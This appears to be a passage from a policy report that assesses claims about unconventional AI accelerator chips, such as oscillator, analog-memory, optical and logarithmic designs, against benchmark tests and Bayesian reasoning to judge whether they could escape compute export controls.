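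A fair comparison also needs current software. Nvidia reports that software alone raised the throughput of its GB300 system by up to 2.7 times within six months. A challenger that tested the same GPU with six-month-old software could therefore overstate its lead nearly threefold.

Nvidia's hardware is also improving quickly. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) compares the company's new Vera Rubin system with the GB300 on Kimi K3, a large open model. Vera Rubin produced 41,414 tokens per second on 101 kilowatts, or about 410 per kilowatt, while the GB300 produced 2,210 on 60 kilowatts, or about 37 per kilowatt. That is an 11-fold gain in one generation, although MLCommons had not yet verified the Vera Rubin result. A challenger ten times as efficient as the GB300 on this task would therefore have no advantage over Vera Rubin.

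The same announcement gives a gain of at most twofold per GPU in training. The inference comparison required at least 50 tokens per second per user, and at that speed the GB300 handled 48 requests at once while Vera Rubin handled 1,024. A lower minimum speed would probably have narrowed the gap. An evaluator should ask for results across a range of speeds and user numbers before accepting any ratio, whether from a start-up or from Nvidia.

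### Large models and training

Small demonstrations reveal little about accumulated noise or communication between chips. The 2026 review includes SpikeGPT, a spiking language model that used about a fifth of the energy of its conventional counterpart. SpikeGPT's two versions had 46 million and 216 million weights, roughly 100 to 1,000 times fewer than frontier models. Outsiders can't run the leading laboratories' secret models to test a chip at that scale, but open models such as Kimi K3 are a reasonable substitute.

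For training, MLPerf measures how long a system takes to bring a model to a set accuracy. On a benchmark based on the open model DeepSeek-V3, 256 Vera Rubin GPUs needed 16 minutes and 1,024 needed about four. Koparkar puts the scaling efficiency at about 97%. A challenger should scale similarly, because a result on 16 chips is weak evidence that 1,000 can work together. The benchmark is open to other designs, and Google (2026) published results for both its TPUs and Nvidia GPUs in the same round.

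A chip that fails the training test could still contribute to training. Developers now improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Generating the attempts is inference, so a good inference chip could take over that step and free GPUs for the rest. Regulators should ask what share of a developer's whole training process the chip could handle.

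### What MLPerf can confirm

Outside confirmation is easiest when everyone runs the same test. In its newest benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, MLCommons (2026) sends requests to a system over a network, varies the number of simultaneous users and plots only the speeds it measured. This avoids what the organization calls "paper performance", or speeds estimated by drawing a line between two real results. Other companies can repeat a maker's test on their own machines. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that AMD's partners came within 4% of AMD's own results. Most of those partners sell AMD systems, so they are not neutral, but such close agreement makes a measurement error less likely.

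MLPerf accepts prototypes in a separate category for research and internal systems, so a maker can enter without a finished product. The rules on models may be a bigger obstacle. MLPerf has a closed division for direct comparisons and an open one for entrants that change the model. According to MLCommons co-founder David Kanter, closed training entries must be mathematically equivalent to the reference model. A spiking network would normally have to enter the open division, where a good result is harder to compare with a GPU's.

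Energy results are rare. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports only two power submissions in a round with 27 submitters. In *MLPerf Power*, Tschand, Rajan and colleagues (2024) collected 1,841 energy measurements from 60 systems, from tiny sensors to data center machines. For very large training systems, though, the method combines the chips' own counters with estimates for the network. It also leaves out the power a data center uses for liquid cooling. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) adds that MLPerf Power needs expensive instruments and ignores features specific to language models, such as how operators divide a model among chips.

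MLPerf also provides little evidence of reliability over time. Its inference rules set minimum test times of one to ten minutes, too short to reveal drift in analog memory. An evaluator should repeat the test after a month without letting the maker reprogram the weights, or count the energy and downtime that reprogramming requires. MLPerf Endpoints reaches a system through a network address, so the system's answers alone cannot prove which chips produced them. Someone has to inspect the machine to rule out a GPU doing the difficult steps.

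Absence from MLPerf is weak evidence of failure. taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that Google did not enter its newest TPU in the April 2026 inference round, although the TPU is the most successful challenger since the GPU. Companies that do enter can choose which models and system sizes to submit, so The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* calls that round's results only partially comparable.

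### What NeuroBench adds

Neuromorphic chips have been even harder to compare. Kashif and colleagues write that chip makers reported results in incompatible units, such as joules per inference or spikes per neuron, and often picked tasks that suited their own designs. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023) proposes a shared benchmark with two tracks. One counts the operations an algorithm needs, usually by running it on ordinary hardware. The other measures the speed and energy use of real neuromorphic systems, so only this track can meet the requirement for results measured on physical chips.

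One of the paper's own examples shows how an operation count can mislead. An ordinary network and a spiking network each had to recognize spoken words. The spiking network needed 365,000 additions per run, about 21 times fewer operations than the ordinary network's 7.85 million multiply-accumulates. But it ran 200 times for each recording, while the ordinary network ran once, so it needed 73 million additions in total, about nine times as many operations. It was also less accurate on the initial set of words, at 93.5% compared with 97.1%. The energy gap could be smaller than the gap in operations, because an addition uses less energy than a multiply-accumulate.

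A spiking network predicted the movement of a monkey's fingertip from its brain signals as accurately as an ordinary network. Both ran equally often, but the spiking one needed only 276 additions each time instead of 3,836 multiply-accumulates. The saving is real, but the network was small, with about 5,000 connections.

The first version of NeuroBench's algorithm track has four tasks, none of which involves a language model. Its operation counts leave out the work of updating each neuron and preparing the data, and it has no measurements designed for analog execution. A good NeuroBench result would therefore be useful evidence about a hearing aid or a brain implant, but it would hardly change the outlook for frontier AI.

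### Software, factories and repeat orders

The test for programmers should start with a model the chip's maker has never seen. An outside team would convert the model with public tools, then report how long the conversion took and how much speed the model lost. An AI coding agent could also do the conversion, since the test is meant to show whether customers can manage without the maker's engineers. A polished online service doesn't show this, because its users see the same interface however long the conversion took.

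To judge manufacturing, regulators would need to know the yield (the share of chips that work) and how much the working chips differ. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* places most fully analog chips of this kind, which also compute with new memory devices, at levels 4 to 5 on the usual nine-level technology readiness scale. At those levels, engineers have tested the parts in a laboratory or a realistic setting, but not a finished product. The paper attributes this to drift and device variation, which reduce both yield and accuracy.

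Commercial analog chips exist. In their 2025 survey of more than 100 products, Reuther and colleagues label five, from three companies, as analog. The survey relies on announced peak figures, so an entry shows that a product is on offer but little about its sales or performance.

Orders are harder to fake than benchmarks, but a first order may only be an experiment, or a way to get a better price from Nvidia. A customer that owns shares in the chip company may be buying to support its investment. A second large order, placed after a year of use and paid for in cash, is much stronger evidence.

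### Commercial success and governance significance

A chip can succeed commercially without weakening governments' control over compute. If a new analog accelerator replaced the GPU but only TSMC could make it, governments might have to rewrite a definition in their rules, but they could still restrict supply from a factory they already watch.

A state that cannot buy GPUs might adopt a new chip even if it is much worse value. Suppose the chip offers only a fifth of the H100's performance per dollar. Matching a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which cost about $625 million, would then take about $3.1 billion. No company with access to Nvidia's products would pay that, but a large state might. Repeat orders from its military or state laboratories would then be as strong a sign of a genuine break as repeat orders from a frontier developer. Such buyers may never publish a benchmark result, so a lack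 of published results is especially weak evidence against a break in these cases.

Three further signs help to show whether a chip lies outside the controls.

| Sign | Why it matters | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive performance from an older process node | Many more factories could make the chip | Universities use old processes because they are cheap |
| No high-bandwidth memory | The maker avoids a controlled part that few firms supply | A small model doesn't need this memory on any chip |
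| Production outside the controlling countries | Those countries cannot simply order the factory to stop | The factory may still depend on imported machines and materials |

Each sign is common on its own. Several neuromorphic systems in *BrainFreeze* use old processes, and nobody considers them a threat to export controls. Huawei's recent Ascend chips come from a Chinese factory, but their design is conventional. Regulators should worry about a chip that shows all three signs and also runs a large current model at competitive speed.

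### How far one result should move an estimate

Bayes' rule combines these signs with the starting odds that a chip is a genuine break. It multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signs are if the chip is a genuine break than if it isn't.

Suppose the starting probability that a chip is a genuine break is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. This is lower than the 3% to 7% estimated earlier for commercial success, since many successful chips would stay within the controls. The chip then passes a test that 80% of genuine breaks would pass by this stage but only 8% of other chips would. A pass is ten times as likely for a genuine break, so the odds rise to 10 to 49 and the probability to 10/59, or 17%. A break is still improbable despite this good evidence because it was very improbable to begin with.

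A press release is much weaker evidence. If 95% of genuine breaks and 60% of other chips come with an impressive ratio in a headline, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6, and the headline raises the probability of a genuine break only from 2% to 3%.

Ten newspapers may then report the result that raised the probability to 17%. After the first article, the others would probably follow whether or not the chip works, so they add almost no evidence and the correct figure is still 17%. A reader who counted three articles as independent results would wrongly multiply the odds by ten three times and get 1,000 to 49, or 95%.

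A second laboratory that repeats the measurement adds information, but perhaps less than another factor of ten, because both teams may use the same flawed method. If the repeated result is three times as likely under a genuine break as without one, the probability of a break rises from 17% to 38%. Evidence of a different kind, such as factory yield data, is more independent. If that evidence were ten times as likely under a genuine break, it would raise the probability from 17% to 67%.

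Failure to pass a test is also evidence against a genuine break. If the chip in the example had not passed by the time 80% of genuine breaks would have, the probability that it was one would fall from 2% to 0.4%. This reasoning works only if the maker had a fair chance to take the test and a reason to publish the result, so it doesn't apply to a secret state project.

### Matching the response to the evidence

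Governments don't have to wait until they are certain of a break. An action is worthwhile if the probability of a break, multiplied by the harm the action would prevent, exceeds the action's cost. Low-cost actions can therefore be worthwhile even when a break is unlikely. The next table assumes that a missed break would cause 1,000 units of harm and that each action would prevent all of it. The harm and cost figures are illustrative.

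| Stage | Typical evidence | Action | Cost in units | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | A measured chip | Follow publications, hiring and orders | 1 | 0.1% |
| Request data | A fair whole-system comparison | Ask for yields, precision, customers and factory locations | 10 | 1% |
| Amend definitions | A large model and outside confirmation | Cover the chip in export rules and training thresholds | 100 | 10% |
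| Control production equipment | Volume manufacture and the three supply-chain signs | Restrict the machines and materials the chip needs | 500 | 50% |

On these numbers, a 2% chance justifies asking for data, 17% justifies changing a definition, and 67% justifies controlling equipment. If an action would prevent only half the harm, the chance needed to justify it doubles. Equipment controls may prevent less than half if the country can already make the machines itself.

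The second stage has a precedent. Ansari notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report large training runs, and that this proved administratively workable before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari adds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the figures companies report. A request for data about a new chip should therefore also ask for a sample that government engineers can test.

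Changing a definition can take a year or two, so a government that expects mass production in 18 months should begin drafting now, even if the probability is still below the threshold. It can wait for more test results before publishing the draft. Ansari warns that hardware controls rely on concentrated manufacturing, which may not last much longer than it takes to develop better controls. This makes delay riskier.

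Acting too early would cause harm that the table's single number doesn't measure. At a probability of 17%, about 83 of every 100 chips that trigger new rules would be false alarms. Many would be research projects or parts for medical devices, and Kashif and colleagues mention implants that could monitor for heart and brain abnormalities using very little power. Researchers who expect a good result to bring export restrictions may also stop publishing, which would remove the evidence the tests depend on. Exemptions for small chips and low-volume research would prevent much of this harm, as would rules that expire unless officials renew them.

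Meters might be a cheaper precaution. Ansari describes a proposal for security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, that track how much computing a chip has done. Ten thousand of them would add up to about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Nobody has built a working prototype yet, but reserving a little space on a new chip would cost its maker far less than an export ban.

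Equipment controls are the hardest to time. If a government waits too long, a rival may buy a production line that is hard to recover, whereas it can withdraw an unnecessary restriction, although the research that restriction discouraged may not return. When a chip shows all three supply-chain signs, there is a good case for requiring licenses before the probability reaches 50%, but only for the few specialized machines the chip needs and not for ordinary factory equipment.

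## Current claims checked against these signs

Eight claims from 2023 to 2026 cover most of the ways a new chip might escape control. Five depend on unusual physics, and the other three concern digital chips and serve as a comparison. None of the eight developers appears to have published the power use of a complete machine running a large, current language model, so none has passed the second of the nine tests. Several have not passed the first either, because they have no finished chip to measure.

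### Physics that so far runs in simulation

Naveen Rao, who sold an earlier chip company to Intel, founded Unconventional AI to compute with electrical oscillators instead of digital logic. According to The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model*, the company raised $475 million in December 2025 and has fewer than 50 employees. In June 2026 it released Un-0, a model that generates small images.

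Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) compares the oscillators to metronomes on a shared table, which affect one another through the table and either fall into step or settle into opposition. Each oscillator in Un-0 follows the rule

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is oscillator i's position in its cycle, ωᵢ is its natural speed, and Kᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator j pulls on it. Training adjusts K and ω. To make an image, the oscillators start at random positions and pull on one another for a set time. A separate decoder, which Shepherd also describes, then turns their final positions into the image.

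The company's goal is to run modern AI on about a thousandth of today's energy. Un-0 saves no energy yet, because it is a software simulation of oscillators that nobody has built. Its images are only 64 by 64 pixels and score 6.74 on FID, which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones (lower is better). The Next Web called the results comparable to Stable Diffusion, but the company says only that Un-0 matches leading methods as they were when first published. Stable Diffusion's first version made images with 64 times as many pixels.

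The main technical doubt is about wiring. Un-0 learns a coupling between every pair of oscillators, so a version with 4,096 oscillators has nearly 17 million couplings. *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* (2026) estimates how much power couplings use, based on measurements from a 28-nanometer oscillator chip. Each oscillator's own circuits use about 113 microwatts, and each coupler adds about 23 microwatts. With only a few couplers per oscillator, generating an image would take 23 microjoules, which is 300 to 3,400 times less than the 7,000 to 79,000 microjoules digital models use. That saving is in line with the company's goal.

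If all 3,136 oscillators in that estimate were connected to one another, an image would take about 2,500 microjoules and the saving would shrink to between 3 and 32 times. Both figures assume 4-bit coupling strengths. Using 8 bits multiplies the energy by 16, to about 40,000 microjoules, which is more than the best digital models use. The estimate is coarse, and couplers made with a newer process would probably use less energy. But the thousandfold figure seems to require sparse wiring, and Un-0 achieved its image quality with full wiring. By Amdahl's law, the decoder and all other conventional parts must together use less than 0.1% of the original energy for the whole system to save a thousandfold.

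Unconventional AI replies that an oscillator is a simple circuit that manufacturers can make in ordinary CMOS, and that the work is at an early stage. According to its *Un-0*, the company has also published the model's weights and code, which makes its claims easy to check. Other researchers soon used the model as a baseline. On 32-by-32-pixel images, *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026) reports quality similar to the baseline's with 1,024 simulated oscillators and better quality with 4,096. Its oscillators can all have the same natural frequency, which would make a chip easier to build.

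In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Naveen Rao's Unconventional AI raises $475M seed* (2025), Rao said he planned to have manufacturable hardware within five years and that talks with TSMC had begun. If the energy efficiency of mainstream chips keeps doubling every 2.1 years, it will be about five times its 2025 level by the end of 2030. A thousandfold lead would then still be about 190-fold, but a lead of 3 to 32 times would fall to between 0.5 and 6 times.

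Rao intends to sell computing over the internet and keep the chips in the company's own systems. Governments would then have one company to supervise instead of thousands of buyers. A successful oscillator chip would still create problems of definition and measurement, because its operations are neither digital nor easy to count. The next informative result would be a fabricated array of a few thousand sparsely connected oscillators that generates images as good as Un-0's, with the decoder's energy use counted in the total.

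### Random bits on real silicon

Extropic, another American start-up, has progressed further with hardware. Its chips run transistors below their normal voltage, as Carver Mead's did, but use the resulting noise as a source of randomness. The basic element, a pbit, flips between 0 and 1 with an adjustable probability. This suits algorithms that draw random samples, because a digital chip needs extra calculation to imitate randomness.

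Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) presents the Z1, a chip with 269,568 pbits that each connect to 16 neighbors. It should use less than one watt. Extropic had sent the finished design to a factory by summer 2026 and plans to give customers early access in 2027. The company says the chip uses up to 10,000 times less energy than GPUs "for the right workloads".

The claimed saving is much smaller for something closer to a language model. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) introduces models that resemble transformers and estimates an energy saving of more than 100 times over an H100. An FPGA, a digital chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture, does the work that the Z1 cannot. The models also differ from ordinary transformers in that they use a local substitute for attention, and each output of a Z1 layer depends on only four inputs, compared with at least 4,096 for a layer of Llama-3-8B.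 A fair test would compare the Z1 system with a GPU running whichever conventional model gives equally good answers.

Size is another limit. With 16 neighbors per pbit, one Z1 has about 2.2 million connections. Extropic's planned cluster of a billion pbits would take about 3,700 chips and have 8 billion connections. If each connection could hold one weight, the cluster could hold one model the size of Llama-3-8B. The real capacity is probably lower, because Z1T uses bundles of pbits to represent ordinary numbers. Extropic also lists only 215,904 adjustable coupling parameters per chip, about a tenth of the number of connections.

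The export formula is awkward to apply to such designs, as the Z1 shows. Suppose each pbit adds up the influence of its 16 neighbors 50 million times a second, and regulators count each influence as a 4-bit multiply-accumulate. The chip's TPP is then about 1,700, just above the lowest limit of 1,600. If only half the pbits update at each step, it is about 860. At that lower figure, a card with 16 of these chips could approach the H100's nominal rating although no single chip reached the limit.

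After Extropic's first launch, customers complained mainly that they did not know how to program the hardware. The company responded with Torx, an open-source programming framework, and a simulator that runs on GPUs. It answers the objection that sparse wiring limits the models by saying that its sparse models improve predictably as they grow, and that the results will guide later chips. It designed the Z1 before it considered transformers.

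The American government already has some influence over the company. In July 2026 Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent for up to $75 million in federal money to develop its chips and make them at an American foundry. The Commerce Department must still complete its review before making a final award. The government could easily use a grant agreement to require test data, or the meters discussed earlier, while there are few chips to track.

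Normal Computing has taped out a chip based on related principles, the CN101, and claims up to 1,000 times the energy efficiency on "targeted" workloads. The word "targeted" matters as much as the type of workload does for Extropic, whose figure fell by a factor of about 100 when the workload resembled a transformer. Stronger evidence from either company would be a measurement of physical chips together with their supporting digital hardware, on a language model that outsiders can also run on a current GPU.

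### Two Chinese laboratory chips

According to the headline, Peking University's chip is up to 478 times as fast as an Nvidia GPU, but the comparison covers one specialized calculation. Maier (2026), in *Turning a Flaw into Feature*, describes what appears to be the same chip, a 40-nanometer design that reconstructs the folded surface of the brain. The software reshapes a smooth surface step by step, without tearing it, until it has the right shape. At each step, a solver finds how far the surface can safely move, a search that took up most of the time on earlier hardware.

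The chip stores numbers in phase-change memory, a material whose electrical resistance depends on its internal structure. The resistance drifts after programming, which is a defect in most analog chips, but the Peking team used the drift in the calculation so that the memory could replace the slow digital search. This works because the problem requires a value that changes over time, whereas a language model requires weights that stay the same.

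The choice of task also favored the chip over the GPU. Each step depends on the one before it, so much of the GPU's parallel hardware probably stays idle. Language models also produce tokens one after another, but each token requires billions of multiply-accumulates that a GPU can perform in parallel. The baseline was also an old GPU, the A100. The figure of 478 may be correct for this calculation, but it doesn't indicate how well the chip would run a language model.

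Tsinghua University's ACCEL is faster in absolute terms but just as specialized. Its developers described it in *Nature* in 2023. Light from an image passes through a patterned mask, which does most of the computing by spreading and recombining the light. Light sensors turn the result into electrical currents, and an analog circuit completes the computation without converting anything to digital form. Processing each image takes 72 billionths of a second.

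News reports said ACCEL was 3.7 times as fast as an A100. The *Nature* paper gives a speed of 4,600 trillion operations per second and says light performs more than 99% of them. Dividing that speed by 3.7 gives about 1,240 trillion, almost exactly the A100's peak rating for 8-bit numbers when it skips zeros. The comparison therefore seems to be between two nominal rates. The 4,600 trillion is presumably the number of operations a digital computer would need for the same transformation.

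ACCEL was tested on simple tasks. It classified pictures of clothing into ten types with 85.5% accuracy, while small digital networks exceed 90% on the same test. On photographs from ImageNet it reached 82.0% with three categories, whereas AlexNet had to choose among 1,000 in 2012. The researchers addressed the doubt about noise by training the optical and electronic parts together, and showed that the chip worked in dim light. They proposed it for wearable devices, self-driving cars and factory inspection, where fast, low-power initial processing of images could be valuable.

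ACCEL's electronics need only a 180-nanometer process, so export controls on advanced manufacturing would not prevent a country from making it. Its nominal speed could also confuse a regulator. If each optical operation counted as 2-bit arithmetic, the chip's TPP would be 9,200, nearly twice the limit of 4,800, although it cannot run a language model. Nvidia's H20 can run one, but its TPP is only 2,368.

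Both chips show some of the supply-chain signs, since they use old processes and don't use high-bandwidth memory, but neither comes close to running a large model. It would be more informative if either university built a chip that stores billions of ordinary neural-network weights and keeps them accurate for weeks.

### Mythic and the return of analog flash

Mythic, an American company founded in 2012, has been trying to sell analog computing for longer than most. Like Intel's ETANN, its chips store weights as charge in flash memory and add up currents to calculate a layer. Its M1076, introduced in 2021, used a 40-nanometer process and held up to 80 million weights, nearly 8,000 times as many as the ETANN. It performed up to 25 trillion operations per second on 3 to 4 watts.

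Those figures come to about 7 trillion operations per second per watt, clearly more than the GPUs of 2021 achieved. But the following year Nvidia announced the H100, with a peak rating of 5.65. The H100 was a data center chip and did not compete directly with Mythic's, which was meant for cameras, drones and other devices that could not fit a large GPU. Still, efficiency alone no longer made Mythic's chip exceptional.

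Mythic ran out of money in November 2022 after raising about $160 million. Investors revived it with $13 million in March 2023. In December 2025, under a new chief executive, it raised another $125 million and claimed a 100-fold energy advantage over GPUs. In November 2026 it combined with Videantis, a German designer of digital processors for video and vision.

The combination looks like Mythic's practical way to address the limit described by Amdahl's law, since analog arrays leave attention and much else to digital circuits. It does not resolve the other doubt, whether weights stored as analog charge stay accurate enough for large language models.

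Capacity would also have to grow. A model with 8 billion weights would fill 100 M1076 chips. Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, reports that the start-up TetraMem has taped out a newer competitor, the MLX300, which holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights in resistive memory. The same model would take 125 of these chips. TetraMem is targeting more than 50 to 80 trillion operations per second per watt for sound, vision and small language models. Its previous chip has passed validation in silicon, but the target for the newly taped-out MLX300 is still a projection.

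If Mythic's approach worked at scale, the main concern would be escape from supply-chain controls, because many more factories can make 40-nanometer chips than 3-nanometer ones. The chips would still need flash memory built into the same silicon, which inspectors could look for. Unlike Unconventional AI, Mythic has shown that it can make working analog chips. It has not yet shown a combined analog and digital system that runs a model with several billion weights at digital accuracy, with the power measured at the wall.

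### Tensordyne's logarithms

Tensordyne's Napier is an ordinary digital chip in most respects, but it represents numbers by their logarithms. To multiply 8 by 32, it can add the exponents of 2³ and 2⁵ to get 2⁸, or 256. Circuits that add are smaller and use less energy than circuits that multiply.

The saving has a cost, because a neural network also has to add the products together, and sums are awkward in logarithmic form:

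log₂(a + b) = log₂a + log₂(1 + 2^(log₂b − log₂a))

A chip has to approximate the last term or convert the numbers back before adding them. Every multiply-accumulate includes one addition, so the efficiency of the whole design depends on how accurate this step is and how few resources it uses. Tensordyne's method, which it calls Pareto, is proprietary.

Converge Digest reports that the company claims up to 17 times as many tokens per watt as systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and 13 times the throughput. HotHardware's *Tensordyne Claims 8x AI Efficiency Boost Over NVIDIA Using Logarithmic Math* gives a factor of 8 and notes that all the figures came from simulations. A later comparison put a 72-chip system at four times the speed of Nvidia's on a fifth of the power, or 20 times the speed per watt. These figures may refer to different models and settings, but their spread resembles that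 of the Ni1000's published speeds.

According to the peak ratings in xpu.pub's *Tensordyne Napier*, the logarithmic Napier chip performs 2,100 trillion 8-bit operations per second on 300 watts, or 7 trillion per watt. Nvidia's Rubin, the newest conventional chip, performs 17,500 trillion on six times the power, or 9.7 trillion per watt. Rubin is more efficient on this measure, so Napier's gain would have to come from something other than peak operations per watt.

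The 13-fold throughput claim compares 288 Napiers with 72 of Nvidia's GB300s on the open model DeepSeek-R1. The Napiers' combined peak arithmetic speed is about 1.7 times as high, so they would have to use a nearly eight times larger share of their peak than the GB300s do. That is possible if the GB300s spend most of their time waiting for memory, as they do when each user demands very fast answers. Tensordyne itself claims the largest advantage in tokens per watt when tokens are generated fast. The gain may come more from memory and links between chips than from logarithmic arithmetic.

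Nvidia has since reported an 11-fold gain in tokens per watt from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, also at high speed per user. If the two comparisons were equivalent, Tensordyne's 17-fold lead would have fallen to about 1.5-fold. The models and settings differ, so the real lead could be higher or lower. Tensordyne plans to start selling Napier in the second half of 2027, when it will compete with Rubin.

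Tensordyne responds to doubts about its simulated figures by saying that its approach has "already been proven in silicon". That may settle whether the arithmetic works, but it cannot show how 288 new chips perform together. The next informative result would be an MLPerf entry that includes measured power and can be compared with Vera Rubin.

Whether Napier succeeds hardly matters for compute governance. Its TPP is about 16,800, slightly above the H100's. It uses TSMC's 3-nanometer process and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so it depends on the same few suppliers as a GPU. If it succeeds, each controlled chip would be more useful, but the chips could still be controlled.

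### Euclyd's memory

Euclyd, a Dutch company founded in 2024 by a former ASML executive, also makes digital chips for inference. Its main innovation is memory. Bits&Chips describes a palm-sized package with 16,384 processors and one terabyte of custom memory that delivers 8,000 terabytes per second, about 2,400 times the H100's rate. The company projects that a rack of 32 packages will produce 7.68 million tokens per second on Llama 4 Maverick while using 125 kilowatts, making it 100 times as power-efficient as "leading alternatives".

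The projected speed is at least consistent with the rack's peak computing rate. Llama 4 Maverick uses about 17 billion weights per token, so this output would take about a quarter of that peak. The hundredfold advantage in energy efficiency is harder to accept. Euclyd's figures come to 61 tokens per second per watt, which implies that the alternatives produce about 0.6. But in May 2025 Nvidia reported up to 72,000 tokens per second on the same model from a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, which draws at most about 14 kilowatts. That is about 5 tokens per second per watt, which reduces Euclyd's lead to about 12 times.

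At 3.97 picojoules per bit, the figure used earlier for off-chip memory, reading 8,000 terabytes per second would take about 254 kilowatts per package, but each package's share of the rack's power is 3.9 kilowatts. Either the system uses its full bandwidth only briefly, or its memory needs about 1/65 as much energy per bit. Placing memory very close to the processors could save a lot of energy, but a claim of savings that large needs a measurement to support it.

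TechRadar's *Obscure EU AI startup outs massive chip with 16,384 SIMD processors* noted that nobody had independently tested Euclyd's claims. Engineers Online's *Euclyd krijgt eerste programmeerbare AI-processor binnen tien weken aan de praat* later reported, on December 2, 2026, that a complete language model was running on several of the company's chips, ten weeks after the first ones arrived from Samsung's factory. This is good evidence that the processor works and that Euclyd's own engineers can program it, but it is not evidence of a hundredfold saving.

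Commercial products will take longer. Udinmwen (2026), in *A tiny Dutch chipmaker just raised $231 million with Samsung’s backing*, expects none before 2028. If mainstream efficiency keeps improving at its usual pace from the 2025 Blackwell result, a 12-fold lead would shrink to about 4.5-fold by then. The next informative results would be the finished memory's energy per bit and then the rack's measured power when running a large open model.

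Euclyd's political position is more unusual than its chip. IO+ describes the company as central to Europe's ambition to have its own computing power, which it attributes partly to export controls and reliance on TSMC. European governments might therefore support Euclyd even if Nvidia's products were better value, and the United States would then have less influence over part of the world's supply. But Samsung makes the chips in a factory that needs advanced equipment from firms such as ASML, so the supply chain still depends on countries that take part in the controls.

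The American definition would probably cover Euclyd's package too. The package's 8,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second give it a TPP of 128,000, about eight times the H100's. The rule on fast memory, which starts at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, would also cover its custom memory. Memory with this bandwidth would have to cover 4 square meters to stay below that threshold.

### The claims side by side

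The first table lists each developer's claims and how the developer supports them. The last entry is Dongfang Suanxin's DF1000, a digital chip with stacked memory.

| Chip or model | Mechanism | Claim | Baseline | Workload | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Un-0 (Unconventional AI) | Coupled oscillators | About 1,000 times less energy, as a goal | Today's machines | Small images | Simulation |
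| Z1 (Extropic) | Random bits | Over 100 times the energy efficiency | H100 | Sparse language model | Estimate |
| Peking University chip | Drifting analog memory | Up to 478 times as fast | A100 | Brain-surface reconstruction | Laboratory chip |
| ACCEL (Tsinghua) | Light and analog circuits | 3.7 times as fast | A100, apparently its peak rating | Simple image recognition | Laboratory chip |
| Mythic's new chips | Analog flash memory | 100 times the energy efficiency | GPUs | Inference | Company claim |
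| Napier (Tensordyne) | Digital logarithms | Up to 17 times the tokens per watt | Blackwell | Language models | Simulation |
| Euclyd's package | Digital, with very fast memory | 100 times the power efficiency | "Leading alternatives" | Llama 4 Maverick | Projection |
| DF1000 (Dongfang Suanxin) | Digital, with stacked memory | 520 trillion 16-bit operations per second | None | Peak arithmetic | Company rating |

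The second table applies the tests. A pass on the first one means only that a complete chip has performed some task.

| Chip or model | Manufacturing route | Status in December 2026 | Tests passed | Escape if it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Un-0 | CMOS; talks with TSMC | No chip | None | Definition, monitoring |
| Z1 | CMOS; American foundry planned | Taped out | None; an earlier, smaller chip works | Definition, hiding |
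| Peking University chip | 40 nm with phase-change memory | Research | First, on one narrow task | Supply chain |
| ACCEL | 180 nm electronics and an optical mask | Research | First, on simple images | Definition, supply chain |
| Mythic's new chips | Flash memory; first generation at 40 nm | In development | First, with older chips | Supply chain, hiding |
| Napier | TSMC 3 nm with high-bandwidth memory | Taped out | None | None |
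| Euclyd's package | Samsung, with custom memory | First chips run a language model | First | None in the near term |
| DF1000 | 14 nm with stacked memory | Shipments expected by the end of 2026 | None confirmed by outsiders | Supply chain |

The chips with the largest claimed advantages over GPUs are the furthest from running a frontier model. As the workload gets closer to an ordinary language model, the claimed advantages shrink and the hardware becomes less novel. This is partly because GPU makers have spent years optimizing for language models, so new chips can beat GPUs more easily on other workloads.

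### The claim closest to mattering

The claim for the DF1000 is the most modest in the first table, but the chip is probably the closest to affecting export controls. It is digital, so noise and drift are not obstacles, and developers could use it for training as well as inference. It needs neither an advanced process node nor separate high-bandwidth memory. If Chinese factories can make it in volume, it will show all three supply-chain signs. About 38,000 of them would match the combined peak rating of 20,000 H100s.

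Cost may not deter a state that cannot buy H100s, so the main obstacle is probably stacking the memory on the processor. Bonding the two reliably takes specialized equipment, and a fault in either layer can ruin the finished chip. A processor made on a 14-nanometer process also produces more heat for the same work, and that heat is directly underneath the memory. Dongfang Suanxin's speed rating does not show yield, actual performance or how easily developers can move their programs to the chip.

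The most informative result would be a sizable open model trained from scratch on 1,000 or more DF1000s, with the training time and power use published. Sales figures could arrive sooner. If the company delivers thousands of chips and a large Chinese developer orders again after using them, that would be stronger evidence than any new peak rating. It also matters whether making the chip requires imported bonding machines, because governments could still control those.

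The current evidence supports gathering information more than imposing new restrictions. A company rating and a delivery date should raise a 2% starting estimate only slightly, perhaps to 3%. On the illustrative costs used earlier, a 3% estimate justifies collecting data on yields, customers and equipment, but is far below the threshold for controls on production machinery. Confirmed training on a large cluster would quickly raise the estimate, because few chips could manage it without being a genuine break.

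Among chips with unusual physics, analog memory chips deserve the most attention. Mythic, TetraMem and the Peking team all have working devices of some kind, and older factories can make several of the designs. The warning sign would be a dense analog chip, made in a Chinese factory, that runs a model with billions of weights almost as accurately as digital hardware does.
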